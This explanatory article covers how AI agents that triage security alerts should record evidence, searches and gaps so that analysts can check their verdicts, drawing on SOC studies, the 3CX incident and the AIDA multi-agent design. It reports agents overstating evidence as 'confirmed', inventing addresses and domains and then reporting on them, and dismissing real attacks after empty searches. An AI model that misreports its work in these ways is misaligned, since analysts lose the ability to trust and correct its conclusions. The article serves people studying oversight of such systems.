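# What an AI system's security incident assessment should record so that analysts can verify it

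## What is an AI incident assessment, and what does it mean to verify one?

An incident assessment is a stated conclusion about what happened on an organisation's computers, whether it was an attack, and how serious it is. Most assessments come from a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American research non-profit MITRE, assigns detecting, analysing and responding to incidents to the SOC.

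People wrote all of these assessments until recently, but software agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of them. The analyst who receives one has to decide whether to believe it, usually with other alerts waiting.

### One alert, from detection to closure

In an invented case, the account of a clerk in a company's finance department signs in at 02:14 from an internet address it has never used before. The address belongs to a hosting company, which rents out servers. At 02:21, a new rule appears in the clerk's mailbox that forwards invoices to an address outside the clerk's company.

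The sign-in and the mail rule both leave entries in a log. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computing asset. Most events are routine, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that breaks the law or a security policy. The sign-in and the mail rule are events, and someone now has to find out whether they add up to an incident.

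The log entries go to a security information and event management system, or SIEM. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines this as software that collects log data from across a network, stores it centrally and analyses it. The SIEM compares new activity with rules and with a baseline of normal business, and a match raises an alert. Analysts can also query the stored logs themselves. Both alerts and queries cover only the logs that reach the SIEM. In the Directorate's example, if a company forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and logins), the SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two.

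In the clerk's case, a rule fires and the alert becomes a ticket in the queue of a tier-1 analyst, the most junior grade in most SOCs. The analyst does a first check, called triage, and then either dismisses the alert, closing it as harmless, or escalates it to more senior analysts in tier 2 or 3, who have more time and often more access. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these outcomes are unequal, because a closed alert may never get a second look. A real attack judged harmless (a false negative) can therefore continue undisturbed, while harmless activity judged an attack (a false positive) wastes an hour of somebody's time.

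Nearly all alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a centre with 20,000 alerts a day would receive about two linked to real attacks. Many of the others are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that particular organisation. Identifying a benign trigger therefore requires knowledge of the organisation.

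The analyst searches the log from the clerk's laptop and finds no matching entries. The analyst also queries the change-ticket system, where IT staff register planned work, but the query times out. These outcomes can look alike to a tired person. The laptop search produced an empty result, meaning that it ran and found no matches. The change-ticket query is a failed query, so it gives no information about whether IT had work planned that night.

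Three hypotheses, or possible explanations of the observed activity, remain. Someone may have stolen the clerk's password and taken over the account. The clerk may have been working late through a VPN, a service that relays a user's traffic through another computer, which would make the sign-in appear to come from a hosting company. Or the IT department may have been running an authorised job on the mailbox. How probable each hypothesis is depends on facts the analyst does not yet have.

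If the analyst escalates, a tier-2 colleague may call the clerk, wait for the change-ticket system to recover, and declare an incident if the facts meet the organisation's criteria. Responders then lock the account, delete the rule, and find out which invoices left the organisation before closing the ticket. If the analyst dismisses the alert, the ticket closes immediately.

### What the agent does

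An LLM by itself takes in text and returns text, while an agent runs the model in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, describes how the agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before picking the next. In alert triage, the actions are mostly searches, and the final output is a verdict with reasons.

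Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built such an agent for a working university SOC that employs students as its tier-1 analysts. They reported on it in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, at a workshop of the computer security conference NDSS in February 2026. The researchers joined the SOC as entry-level analysts and learned the job before trying to automate parts of it. Their agent uses gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The model runs on the SOC's own machines, so no log data leaves the building. The agent can query two log stores, Splunk and Microsoft Sentinel, and search internal records of devices and their users. It can also look things up on VirusTotal, a public service that combines results from dozens of security scanners.

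A ticket from November 2025 shows the loop at work. A network sensor had matched traffic from inside the university to a domain that a detection signature ties to a backdoor's command server, the machine from which an intruder steers infected computers. The agent went through six steps:

1. It pulled the matching traffic from Splunk.
2. It looked up the domain and its address on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 scanners flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
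3. It searched Sentinel for the internal address behind the traffic.
4. It used the network's address-assignment records to find which device had held that address.
5. It found the device's registered owner in the staff directory.
6. It wrote a report, which concluded that an intruder had probably compromised the device and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

In the report, the agent called the domain a "confirmed" command server. Only 17 of 95 scanners flagged it, which isn't enough to confirm that. But the agent put the count next to the word "confirmed" and attached the query results, so a reader can see that the word is too strong.

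Each report from this agent contains a verdict, the reasoning, the evidence, recommendations, and any indicators of compromise, which are addresses, file fingerprints and other traces used to recognise an attack. The system also logs every tool call the agent makes. Banstola and colleagues count that log as part of the investigation record, the documentation behind an assessment. A full record includes the evidence, hypotheses, reasoning steps, confidence and gaps.

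Other designs give the model less freedom. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, split the work among three separate model calls. The first plans the searches, choosing mainly from a menu of prepared queries. The second summarises the results, and the third uses that summary to give a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. If the case needs further investigation, it goes through the process once more. The clerk's case would seem to need this while the change-ticket query is still unanswered. The drawback for anyone checking the design is that the third call receives only the summary, so a log entry that the summary omits cannot influence the verdict.

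The university agent also got a ticket wrong, and how the error came to light matters more here than the success. The alert read "Possible SQL injection obfuscated via REVERSE function". SQL injection is an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent took the signature match and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, judged the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the server and blocking the outside address. The analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an ordinary image file whose name contained "Reverse(1)". It contained no database commands, and the traffic pattern fitted an automated web crawler. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

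The instructions in the paper's appendix tell the agent to inspect payloads and to avoid relying too heavily on VirusTotal. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers wrote that line before this ticket or in response to it.

There is little evidence that the agent helps, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. They timed eight tickets, each worked once by hand and once with the agent, and the people doing the timing had built the tool. They report an average time saving of about 40 per cent. Their timings add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36 per cent. Nearly all of that saving comes from the four tickets that the researcher had already solved by hand before using the agent. On the four where the agent went first, the total fell from just under 42 minutes to 40. The paper does not report how many verdicts were right or wrong.

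*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related agent's results on ten tickets. In eight, the agent found relevant threat intelligence. In the other two, it brought in irrelevant material or invented indicators, including addresses and domain names that were not in the ticket, then looked them up and wrote incorrect reports from the results. The researchers could see this because the system had logged every tool call. A reader with only the finished report would have seen a real lookup result for an address that had nothing to do with the case.

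### Cause, justification and check

Suppose an agent investigates the clerk's ticket and concludes that the incident is a high-severity account takeover. An analyst who asks why could mean several things.

The analyst may want to know what in the model, its instructions and its input caused the output. For example, the phrase "hosting company" may have strongly influenced the agent's answer, or its instructions may have required it to treat every new forwarding rule as hostile. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and a faithful explanation is information about the model.

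The analyst may instead want a justification, meaning facts about the account that support the conclusion. One such fact is that a rule sending invoices out of the company was created seven minutes after an unfamiliar sign-in. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for a loan application, between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". They also describe a bank whose explanation cites stable employment when the model never used it. That explanation gets the cause wrong, though stable employment may still bear on whether the applicant will repay.

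Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explaining what caused a model's output does not justify that output, even if the model always predicts correctly and the explanation describes it perfectly. Testing the model's reliability means comparing its predictions with outcomes, and testing the explanation's faithfulness means comparing it with the model. Neither test examines how the phenomenon being modeled works, so a claim about that needs outside evidence. Oh and Jin do grant that a good track record is some reason to believe the next prediction. They are writing about scientific models, but the argument applies fairly well to the SOC. If an agent is usually right, analysts have some reason to believe its verdict on the clerk, but even a complete account of its inner workings would not establish who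 was at the keyboard at 02:14.

A justification can be clear and relevant but still false. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) separates several qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation may make sense to its user and still misdescribe the model, get the facts wrong, or break the standards of the field. The agent's first report on the image file made sense, but it could still have been wrong, so the analyst may also want a way to check the conclusion without relying on the agent's word.

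*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) bases a theory of useful explanations on verification, which it defines as the process of determining whether a proposed answer is correct. In the standard illustration, an AI system reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding the route.

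That check doesn't depend on how the system found the route. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful and still useful, as when someone reaches an answer by intuition and afterwards writes a valid proof. By contrast, the complete list of weights in a large linear model is a faithful account of how it works, but nobody could use it to check an answer by hand. Fok concludes that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether a person can verify the result, but accepts that faithful explanations help people learn over time what a system is good at. A SOC that runs the same agent on thousands of tickets also has reason to care about faithful explanations, since an engineer who wants to repair the agent needs to know what causes its errors.

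To verify an incident assessment is to establish whether its conclusion is correct without relying on trust in the agent. Nie and colleagues find that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet ones whose behaviour outsiders can audit.

An assessment of a security alert is harder to verify than a solution to a maze. A valid route proves that the maze can be solved, although, as Fok notes, a route that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. Most evidence in a SOC is less conclusive than a valid route. For example, the log entry for the clerk's forwarding rule proves that the rule exists but does not show who wanted it there. Verification is therefore a matter of degree, and a record can help analysts a great deal by making each step easy to repeat.

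For the clerk's ticket, the analyst could check the assessment in a few easy steps. The agent gives the identifier of the 02:14 sign-in entry, and the analyst opens that entry. The agent also gives the exact text of the laptop search, and the analyst reruns it over a longer period to see whether that laptop sends any logs to the SIEM at all. The agent reports that the change-ticket query timed out and includes the error message. The analyst retries that query at 09:00 and then calls the clerk.

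## Why is a conclusion without its reasons hard to check?

If the agent on the clerk's ticket had written only "account takeover, high severity", the analyst would have no log entry to open and no search to rerun. They could still check how often the agent is right, but attacks are so rare that even a very good track record is weak evidence that its conclusion on any one ticket is correct.

### What an error rate leaves open

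In a hypothetical example, a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, and 20 of them come from real attacks. An AI system flags 95 per cent of the attacks and mistakenly flags 2 per cent of the harmless alerts. It dismisses the rest.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | about 200 | about 219 |
| Dismissed | 1 | about 9,780 | about 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 219 flagged alerts (8.7 per cent) are real attacks. Harmless alerts are so common that the 2 per cent flagged by mistake are still ten times the number of attacks. An analyst who receives a flag without reasons should expect a more than 90 per cent chance that it is wrong.

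That figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, so the same system's verdict can be far more reliable in one SOC than in another. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs. One reported that about one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another put it at 50 in every 200. At the first rate, a flag from the system in the example would be right about 32 per cent of the time, and at the second about 94 per cent. At one attack in 10,000 alerts, the rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large SOC, fewer than one flag in 200 would be right.

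Dismissals are even harder to check. The 9,781 dismissed alerts include one attack, and a random sample of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. A reviewer would have to read about 4,900 dismissals to have an even chance of finding it. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The system classifies about 98 per cent of alerts correctly, but a program that dismissed every alert would get about 99.8 per cent right.

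If the AI system recorded its reasons for each dismissal, the reviewer would not have to sample dismissals at random. They could start with those made after a failed query, or those based on an assumption that a machine belongs to the IT department.

Few teams seem to measure how many attacks their AI tools miss. In a survey of 536 security and IT practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 25 per cent said they track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, while 45 per cent track savings in time and cost (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). Recall is harder to measure than savings because a team needs some way to find the attacks its AI missed.

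### Repeat the investigation or accept the verdict

An analyst who gets a verdict without reasons must either trust it or redo the investigation, and Bromiley notes that redoing it uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. The verdict contains no smaller claim that the analyst could check in a minute, such as that a clerk's account signed in from a hosting company at 02:14. To check a verdict of "account takeover", the analyst has to find out what evidence exists and then gather it, which the system has supposedly just done.

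At ten minutes per alert, reinvestigating the 219 flagged alerts in the example would take about 36 hours, and reinvestigating the dismissed ones would take about 1,630 hours, or 40 working weeks.

SOCs do not have that time. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that a large company receives more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55 per cent of alerts were not investigated and only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigated every alert. Dropzone sells AI for this work, so it has an interest in reporting a large backlog, but the two accounts roughly agree.

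Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs also judge their analysts by the number of tickets they close, which gives analysts a reason to accept a plausible dismissal quickly. In SOCs that monitor other companies for a fee, analysts can instead feel pressure to report too much. An engineer at one of these told the researchers that most analysts were afraid of failing to report something, so they sent customers a great many alarms. Both pressures give analysts a motive to decide before checking, and a verdict without reasons makes checking slower.

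Knowledge of the organisation is the other difficulty. Besides their survey, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The 99 per cent in their title is one interviewee's estimate of the share of false positives, and the researchers attribute most of it to benign triggers. Telling a benign trigger from an attack often took a fact that was in no log:

- One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company.
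- Another saw a flood of network diagnostic messages, which came from a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about.
- An analyst took a silent network for a problem before realising that the customer might not work on Fridays.

Some analysts could not get such facts even if they asked, because they lacked the security clearance to see diagrams of the networks they were protecting.

An analyst who knows the missing fact can use it only if they can see where it applies. One of the seven SOCs had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the database command that deletes a table, so every sale triggered a SQL injection alarm. An analyst who saw the matching text next to the customer's name could close the ticket in seconds, but the same analyst, given only "SQL injection, high severity", would have to look through the web server's logs.

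In Bromiley's survey, 65 per cent of practitioners said an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said it had happened more than 20 times. The most common difficulty, reported by 40 per cent, was transparency and trust in AI decisions. Only 30 per cent were confident in letting AI confirm a real threat without human review. In a 2026 survey about outsourced monitoring that uses AI, conducted by the research firm Omdia and published by the security vendor Rapid7, the most common expectation of a provider, at 55 per cent, was visibility into how the AI makes its decisions.

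These are opinions, and vendors paid for much of the research, though companies selling AI have little reason to exaggerate distrust of it. The question about wrong directions also can't provide an error rate, because nobody counted how often the same tools gave the right direction.

Security teams have adopted AI faster than they have adopted ways to check its output. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79 per cent of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow. He warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

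### Can human analysts explain their own verdicts?

What SOC analysts write is not an established standard for good reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) looked for earlier research on this question and found only one study that came close. Kersten and colleagues had four analysts work through ten alerts each. The analysts got 36 of 40 right, at a median of ten minutes per alert, but they chose their reasons from a prepared list instead of writing their own.

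Moosmann and colleagues wanted analysts to explain themselves in their own words. In April 2025, they gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking countries six cases from that SOC's alerts. The cases were a few weeks old, so nobody would remember them, and covered 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had 30 minutes for all six cases, about five minutes each. They could use their normal tools, including the SIEM and a database of the company's devices, but could not use AI or talk to each other.

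For each case, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. Three researchers then judged the explanations. An explanation generally passed if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if it would help another analyst. It failed automatically if the verdict was wrong.

| Case | What caused the alert | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
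| 1 | Scheduled scan for weaknesses | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | Blocked connection to an attacker's command server | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | Windows testing its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Repeated messages from an unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | Malicious script, already quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The analysts reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83 per cent. The explanation was also right in only 22 of those 60. It was wrong or vague in 35 and missing in three. The other 12 verdicts were wrong or missing.

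The paper gives three different percentages for those 22 decisions: 31 per cent of all 72 decisions, 37 per cent of the 60 correct verdicts, and 39 per cent in the abstract, which matches 22 of the 57 correct verdicts that came with any explanation. The case-by-case results add up to 23 correct explanations, one more than the summary gives, but this barely changes the percentages.

An inconsistency over case 4 matters more. The paper lists it as a trivial false positive because the traffic was a routine Windows check, but calls the alert a true alarm in a footnote because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts credited on case 4 were wrong and the other three were right, and the total would fall from 60 correct verdicts to 54, or 75 per cent. The researchers had checked every case against the SOC's incident documentation, so even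 a carefully prepared answer key can leave doubt about what happened.

Many of the failed explanations repeated the alert. For the command-server case, some analysts gave the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet", or pasted the SIEM's output. For the malicious script, some wrote that the security software had recognised it as malicious, which would be true of any alert from that software. The better explanations combined several log fields with the device database. One analyst tied the script to a penetration test, an authorised mock attack, because the file name contained the words "hack tool" and the user account was strange.

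Case 2 shows how much a valid reason can depend on local rules. One analyst explained the traffic as "download Ubuntu" (a common operating system). That was more or less true, but this SOC considers software downloads worth investigating, so the explanation didn't justify closing the ticket. The valid reason was a firewall rule that explicitly allowed the developers' traffic. The only explanation that passed was "developer test", and one of the three researchers thought even that was too vague.

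Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the correct verdicts, and some participants told them so. They also accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most participants wanted more time, although the one who finished early, after 18 minutes, was among the three weakest. Many complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the device database. The percentages may not apply elsewhere, because all 12 participants came from one SOC and a third had done the job for less than six months.

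Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who plans to grade an AI agent against old tickets, because a ticket with the right verdict may contain the wrong reason or none. An agent that correctly named the developers' firewall rule would disagree with most of the explanations in case 2, and an agent trained to imitate them could learn to repeat the alert's name as its reason. A SOC that wants to test explanations has to establish the cause of each alert separately, then have someone who knows the organisation judge the explanations.

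### What feature scores tell an analyst

Analysts complained about unexplained alerts well before LLM agents arrived. Several of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed described commercial detection tools as black boxes. An alert might come with a one-sentence description while the vendor kept the detection logic secret. Analysts then had to inspect the network traffic to work out what had set off the alarm, which they could not do if the traffic was encrypted. One interviewee said he could not have "high respect" for an alarm that came without a reason.

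Machine-learning detectors made this worse because many produce only a score. Researchers tried to fix that with methods that estimate how much each feature, or item of input data, contributed to the score. In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov tested the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, with people who work in a security operations centre (SOC).

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the data behind an alert and runs the detector on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model shows which features most influenced the detector's scores for data similar to that alert's.

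SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players according to what each one adds. Suppose a detector scores the clerk's activity from 0 to 1. The score is 0.1 with neither suspicious fact, 0.3 with only the unfamiliar sign-in, 0.5 with only the forwarding rule, and 0.9 with both. Adding the sign-in raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes after the rule, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.3. The same calculation gives the rule 0.5. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Since a real detector usually needs a value for every feature, SHAP simulates a missing feature by replacing its value with random ones from representative data.

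Eriksson and Grov showed ten people from one security operations center (SOC) two alerts about scans for open entry points on a network. The first came from a hand-written signature that triggers when one address sends more than 50 packets of a certain type in a second. The second came from a small neural network and included LIME and SHAP tables of the three most influential features. The top row of the SHAP table listed a protocol field with the value "ipv6-no" and a score of 0.18.

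One interviewee said the tables showed him values he would never have thought of checking, and that he could save time by starting with the most important. But the group as a whole saw no time advantage over the signature. The interviewees also found that the machine-learning alerts did not explain enough to support a decision, and many wanted to know more about the model itself.

An analyst can check the signature by counting packets but has no comparable way to check the SHAP table. The analyst can confirm that the protocol field contains "ipv6-no", but the figure of 0.18 describes the detector, and no log entry would show whether "ipv6-no" is a sign of an attack. A method of this kind also cannot score something the detector never received as input, such as a change ticket in the clerk's case.

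When asked what makes a good alert, the interviewees said they wanted to know what it was meant to detect, which machines were internal, where the sensor sat on the network, and what earlier analysts had concluded about similar alerts. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) makes the related criticism that most explanation methods were designed for debugging or regulation, so they can overwhelm analysts with detail or leave out what matters.

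Eriksson and Grov collected opinions about one type of attack and did not measure whether the tables led to better verdicts. LLM agents can at least write their reasons in ordinary language. Other researchers have tested whether analysts who see an AI's reasons catch its mistakes.

### The 3CX warnings

In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in updates to the desktop app of 3CX, which supplies internet telephone systems to more than 600,000 customers. The security company SentinelOne (2023) recorded a spike in detections of the app from 22 March. Its software flagged the app's behaviour, and blocked and quarantined the installers.

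That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other people's security products were flagging the app too. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) quotes the thread. The alerts had short labels that included the terms "shellcode" (a small piece of code that attackers often use to take control of a program) and "code injection". Some customers decided that the alerts were false positives and set their security software to allow the app. According to TechTarget, forum moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne and advised customers to contact that company.

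3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that his team did check the alert. They looked the app up on VirusTotal, which "gave our app the all clear", so they considered the alert a false positive. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his email, in which he added that such alerts were not unusual for internet phone apps. The team checked again a few days later and got the same result.

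There were other reasons to think the app was safe. Sophos explained that 3CX itself had apparently built and distributed the infected versions, so they carried the company's valid digital signature and almost certainly came from its official download server. Huntress analyzed the malware and found that one component waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, so there might have been little else to see during the first week.

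On 29 March, CrowdStrike, another security company, published its findings, and SentinelOne and Sophos issued alerts. 3CX then apologised, listed the affected versions, and traced the problem to a library, a component file bundled with the app. Galea said the company received the first report on the evening of 29 March, according to IT Pro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. By then, customers had spent a week posting about security alerts on 3CX's forum.

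VirusTotal's scanners did not recognise the file, and the team read this as evidence of safety, but the same result would be expected for new malware as well as for a harmless app. SentinelOne had detected something the app did while it was running, so the two results were compatible. The second lookup repeated a test that could not establish whether the app was safe.

If an alert had named the library and described what it did in memory, 3CX would have known where to look. It might still not have looked, since the labels already mentioned code injection and the company had the source code of its own app.

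Analysts can take a long time to work out why an AI system reached a conclusion, even with good access to the data. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how the company's security software blocked the 3CX app on its own. One customer complained that the software had "demolished" a call centre, and some overrode the block. The article is marketing, but it reports that the company's own researchers needed almost a day to work out from the logs what their AI had detected.

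## Where do AI investigations go wrong, and can a second AI catch the errors?

When 3CX's staff looked up their app on VirusTotal and found no detections, they took this as evidence that the app was safe. AI agents make similar mistakes when they triage alerts. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues reported testing five ways to organise an agent's work on the same 1,247 alerts. Every approach dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the real attacks, and the agent was far more likely to dismiss an attack when its searches found nothing.

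The researchers then built AIDA, a system in which other AI agents challenge and judge the first agent's verdict. AIDA missed only 3.1 per cent of the attacks. But in the main test, the reviewing agents corrected false alarms and never caught an attack that the first agent had proposed to dismiss.

### Five ways to investigate the same alert

The test uses ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues made from the recorded logs of a four-day attack scenario on a company network. They replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts on both attacks and ordinary activity. The agent starts with only one alert but can search the surrounding logs by machine, user, address or time. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and give its reasons. The correct answers stay hidden until scoring.

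Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack, almost all from two phases. Directory enumeration, in which an attacker requests long lists of web addresses to see which exist, produced 126, and a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for publishing websites, produced 94. The harmless alerts include 433 successful logins to a mail server.

All five approaches used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the same search tools.

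| Approach | How the agent works | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result, up to five | about half |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | about half |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its answer | 70.2% |

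Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best and used the fewest tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), at about 5,000 per alert. CoVe used more than 33,000 per alert and missed the most attacks.

The approaches often missed different attacks, and all five missed the same 26 of the 225. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would therefore have caught the other 199 attacks (88 per cent), but it would also have raised 143 false alarms. Majority voting, by contrast, misses an attack when one run recognises it and two don't. This may partly explain why Self-Consistency raised few false alarms but missed more than half the attacks.

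### When a search finds nothing

The agents dismissed attacks far more often when none of their searches returned a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attacks in that case, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned a record. The corresponding figures were 96.2 and 37.6 per cent for Self-Refine, and 80.0 and 27.6 per cent for Direct-Prompt. Empty searches made almost no difference for harmless alerts, because the agents dismissed nearly all of those anyway.

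Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended in a dismissal without a single record. The alert was harmless in 937 of them and an attack in 211, so 81.6 per cent of these dismissals were right. Since 82.0 per cent of all the alerts in the sample were harmless, the agents would have done about as well by closing alerts at random.

An empty result can be evidence, but only about exactly what the agent searched for. If an agent looks for other requests to a web address that the attacker tried once, it will find none, but a search for everything else the same visitor requested might show hundreds of attempts within a minute. None of the five approaches included a check on whether the agent had searched widely enough. An analyst can check this only if the record includes the search as well as its result.

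More searching did not fix the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attacks when every search returned something, but only 11.9 per cent after two empty results. The two approaches escalated similar numbers of the 120 attacks for which both found records (85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct), but ReAct ended up with no records far more often.

This is a correlation, since Tsegai and colleagues did not add or remove records to see whether the verdict changed. An attack that leaves few related traces may also be harder to recognise. Empty results also can't explain most of the errors. The five approaches missed attacks 602 times in total, and in 391 of those cases the agent had found at least one record and still dismissed the alert.

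The agents were also no more careful about dismissing an alert than about escalating one, even though nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. They made roughly the same number of searches before either decision, but in four of the five approaches, fewer searches returned anything before a dismissal than before an escalation. CoVe, for example, averaged 1.68 successful searches before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation.

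### When an agent reviews its own answer

An obvious remedy is to have the agent check its work before it answers. Self-Refine and CoVe both do this, and both got worse.

Self-Refine changed its verdict on 95 alerts during the review, correcting 16 wrong verdicts but making 79 right ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine's new errors were mostly false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. CoVe's were mostly missed attacks, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

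In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new record since its first answer, so it reached a different verdict from the same evidence. Tsegai and colleagues attribute the damage to the review taking place in the same running text as the investigation, where the model sees its earlier reasoning while it judges the result. The numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. The first verdicts were right far more often than they were wrong, so a review that changed verdicts with little regard to the evidence would introduce more errors than it corrected.

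A line in the investigation record such as "I have reviewed this conclusion and confirm it" is weak evidence. It would be more useful to know whether the review found anything new.

### How AIDA works

AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) splits the work among four components. Three are LLM agents with different instructions: a Strategist that investigates, an Adversary that challenges, and a Judge that decides. The fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software that runs the searches.

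The components communicate through an append-only Investigation Ledger, where they can add entries but cannot change or delete earlier ones. If the verdict changes, the old verdict and the objection to it remain in the ledger.

An alert goes through these steps:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests a search.
2. The Executor runs it, retries it if it fails for a temporary reason, and adds the outcome to the ledger. Each entry names the operation and marks an empty result differently from a failed query.
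3. The Strategist can request up to five searches. It then has to commit to a thesis, which consists of a verdict, the ledger entries that support it, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks whether the facts in the thesis appear in the ledger. It can then object that some evidence contradicts the thesis, or that a specific piece of evidence is missing. It cannot run searches of its own.
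5. The Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either gives a final verdict or sends the Strategist back with a question to investigate. After three rounds it has to decide.

The commitment in step 3 gives the Adversary a fixed claim to test. Withholding the private reasoning is meant to stop the Adversary from adopting the Strategist's view of the case, as may have happened when Self-Refine and CoVe reviewed their own output.

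The Judge also applies a stricter test to dismissals. It escalates an alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity, and dismisses one only if evidence explains the activity as harmless or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert.

The Judge's actual instructions, which the paper prints in an appendix, also allow a dismissal when the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. An intruder who logs in normally with a stolen password might leave no such sign.

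### The mail login

Tsegai and colleagues illustrate the process with an alert about a user, rebecca.blake, who had logged in to the mail server from an address inside the company. The detection rule rated the alert's severity 3 out of 15.

The Strategist found seven successful logins to her account from that address within three minutes. It argued that this was too fast for a person and looked like a script. It added that the alert fell under "Valid Accounts", a standard category for attackers who use real credentials, and that there was no harmless explanation for the logins so far. Its thesis, with a confidence of 0.95, was that the alert was a real attack.

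The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. A mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The "Valid Accounts" category applies to every successful login, so it gives no information about this one in particular. The Adversary rated the strength of its challenge at 0.85.

The Judge agreed and correctly dismissed the alert, with a confidence of 0.90. It found no concrete evidence of an attack and considered the search of the account's recent history complete enough.

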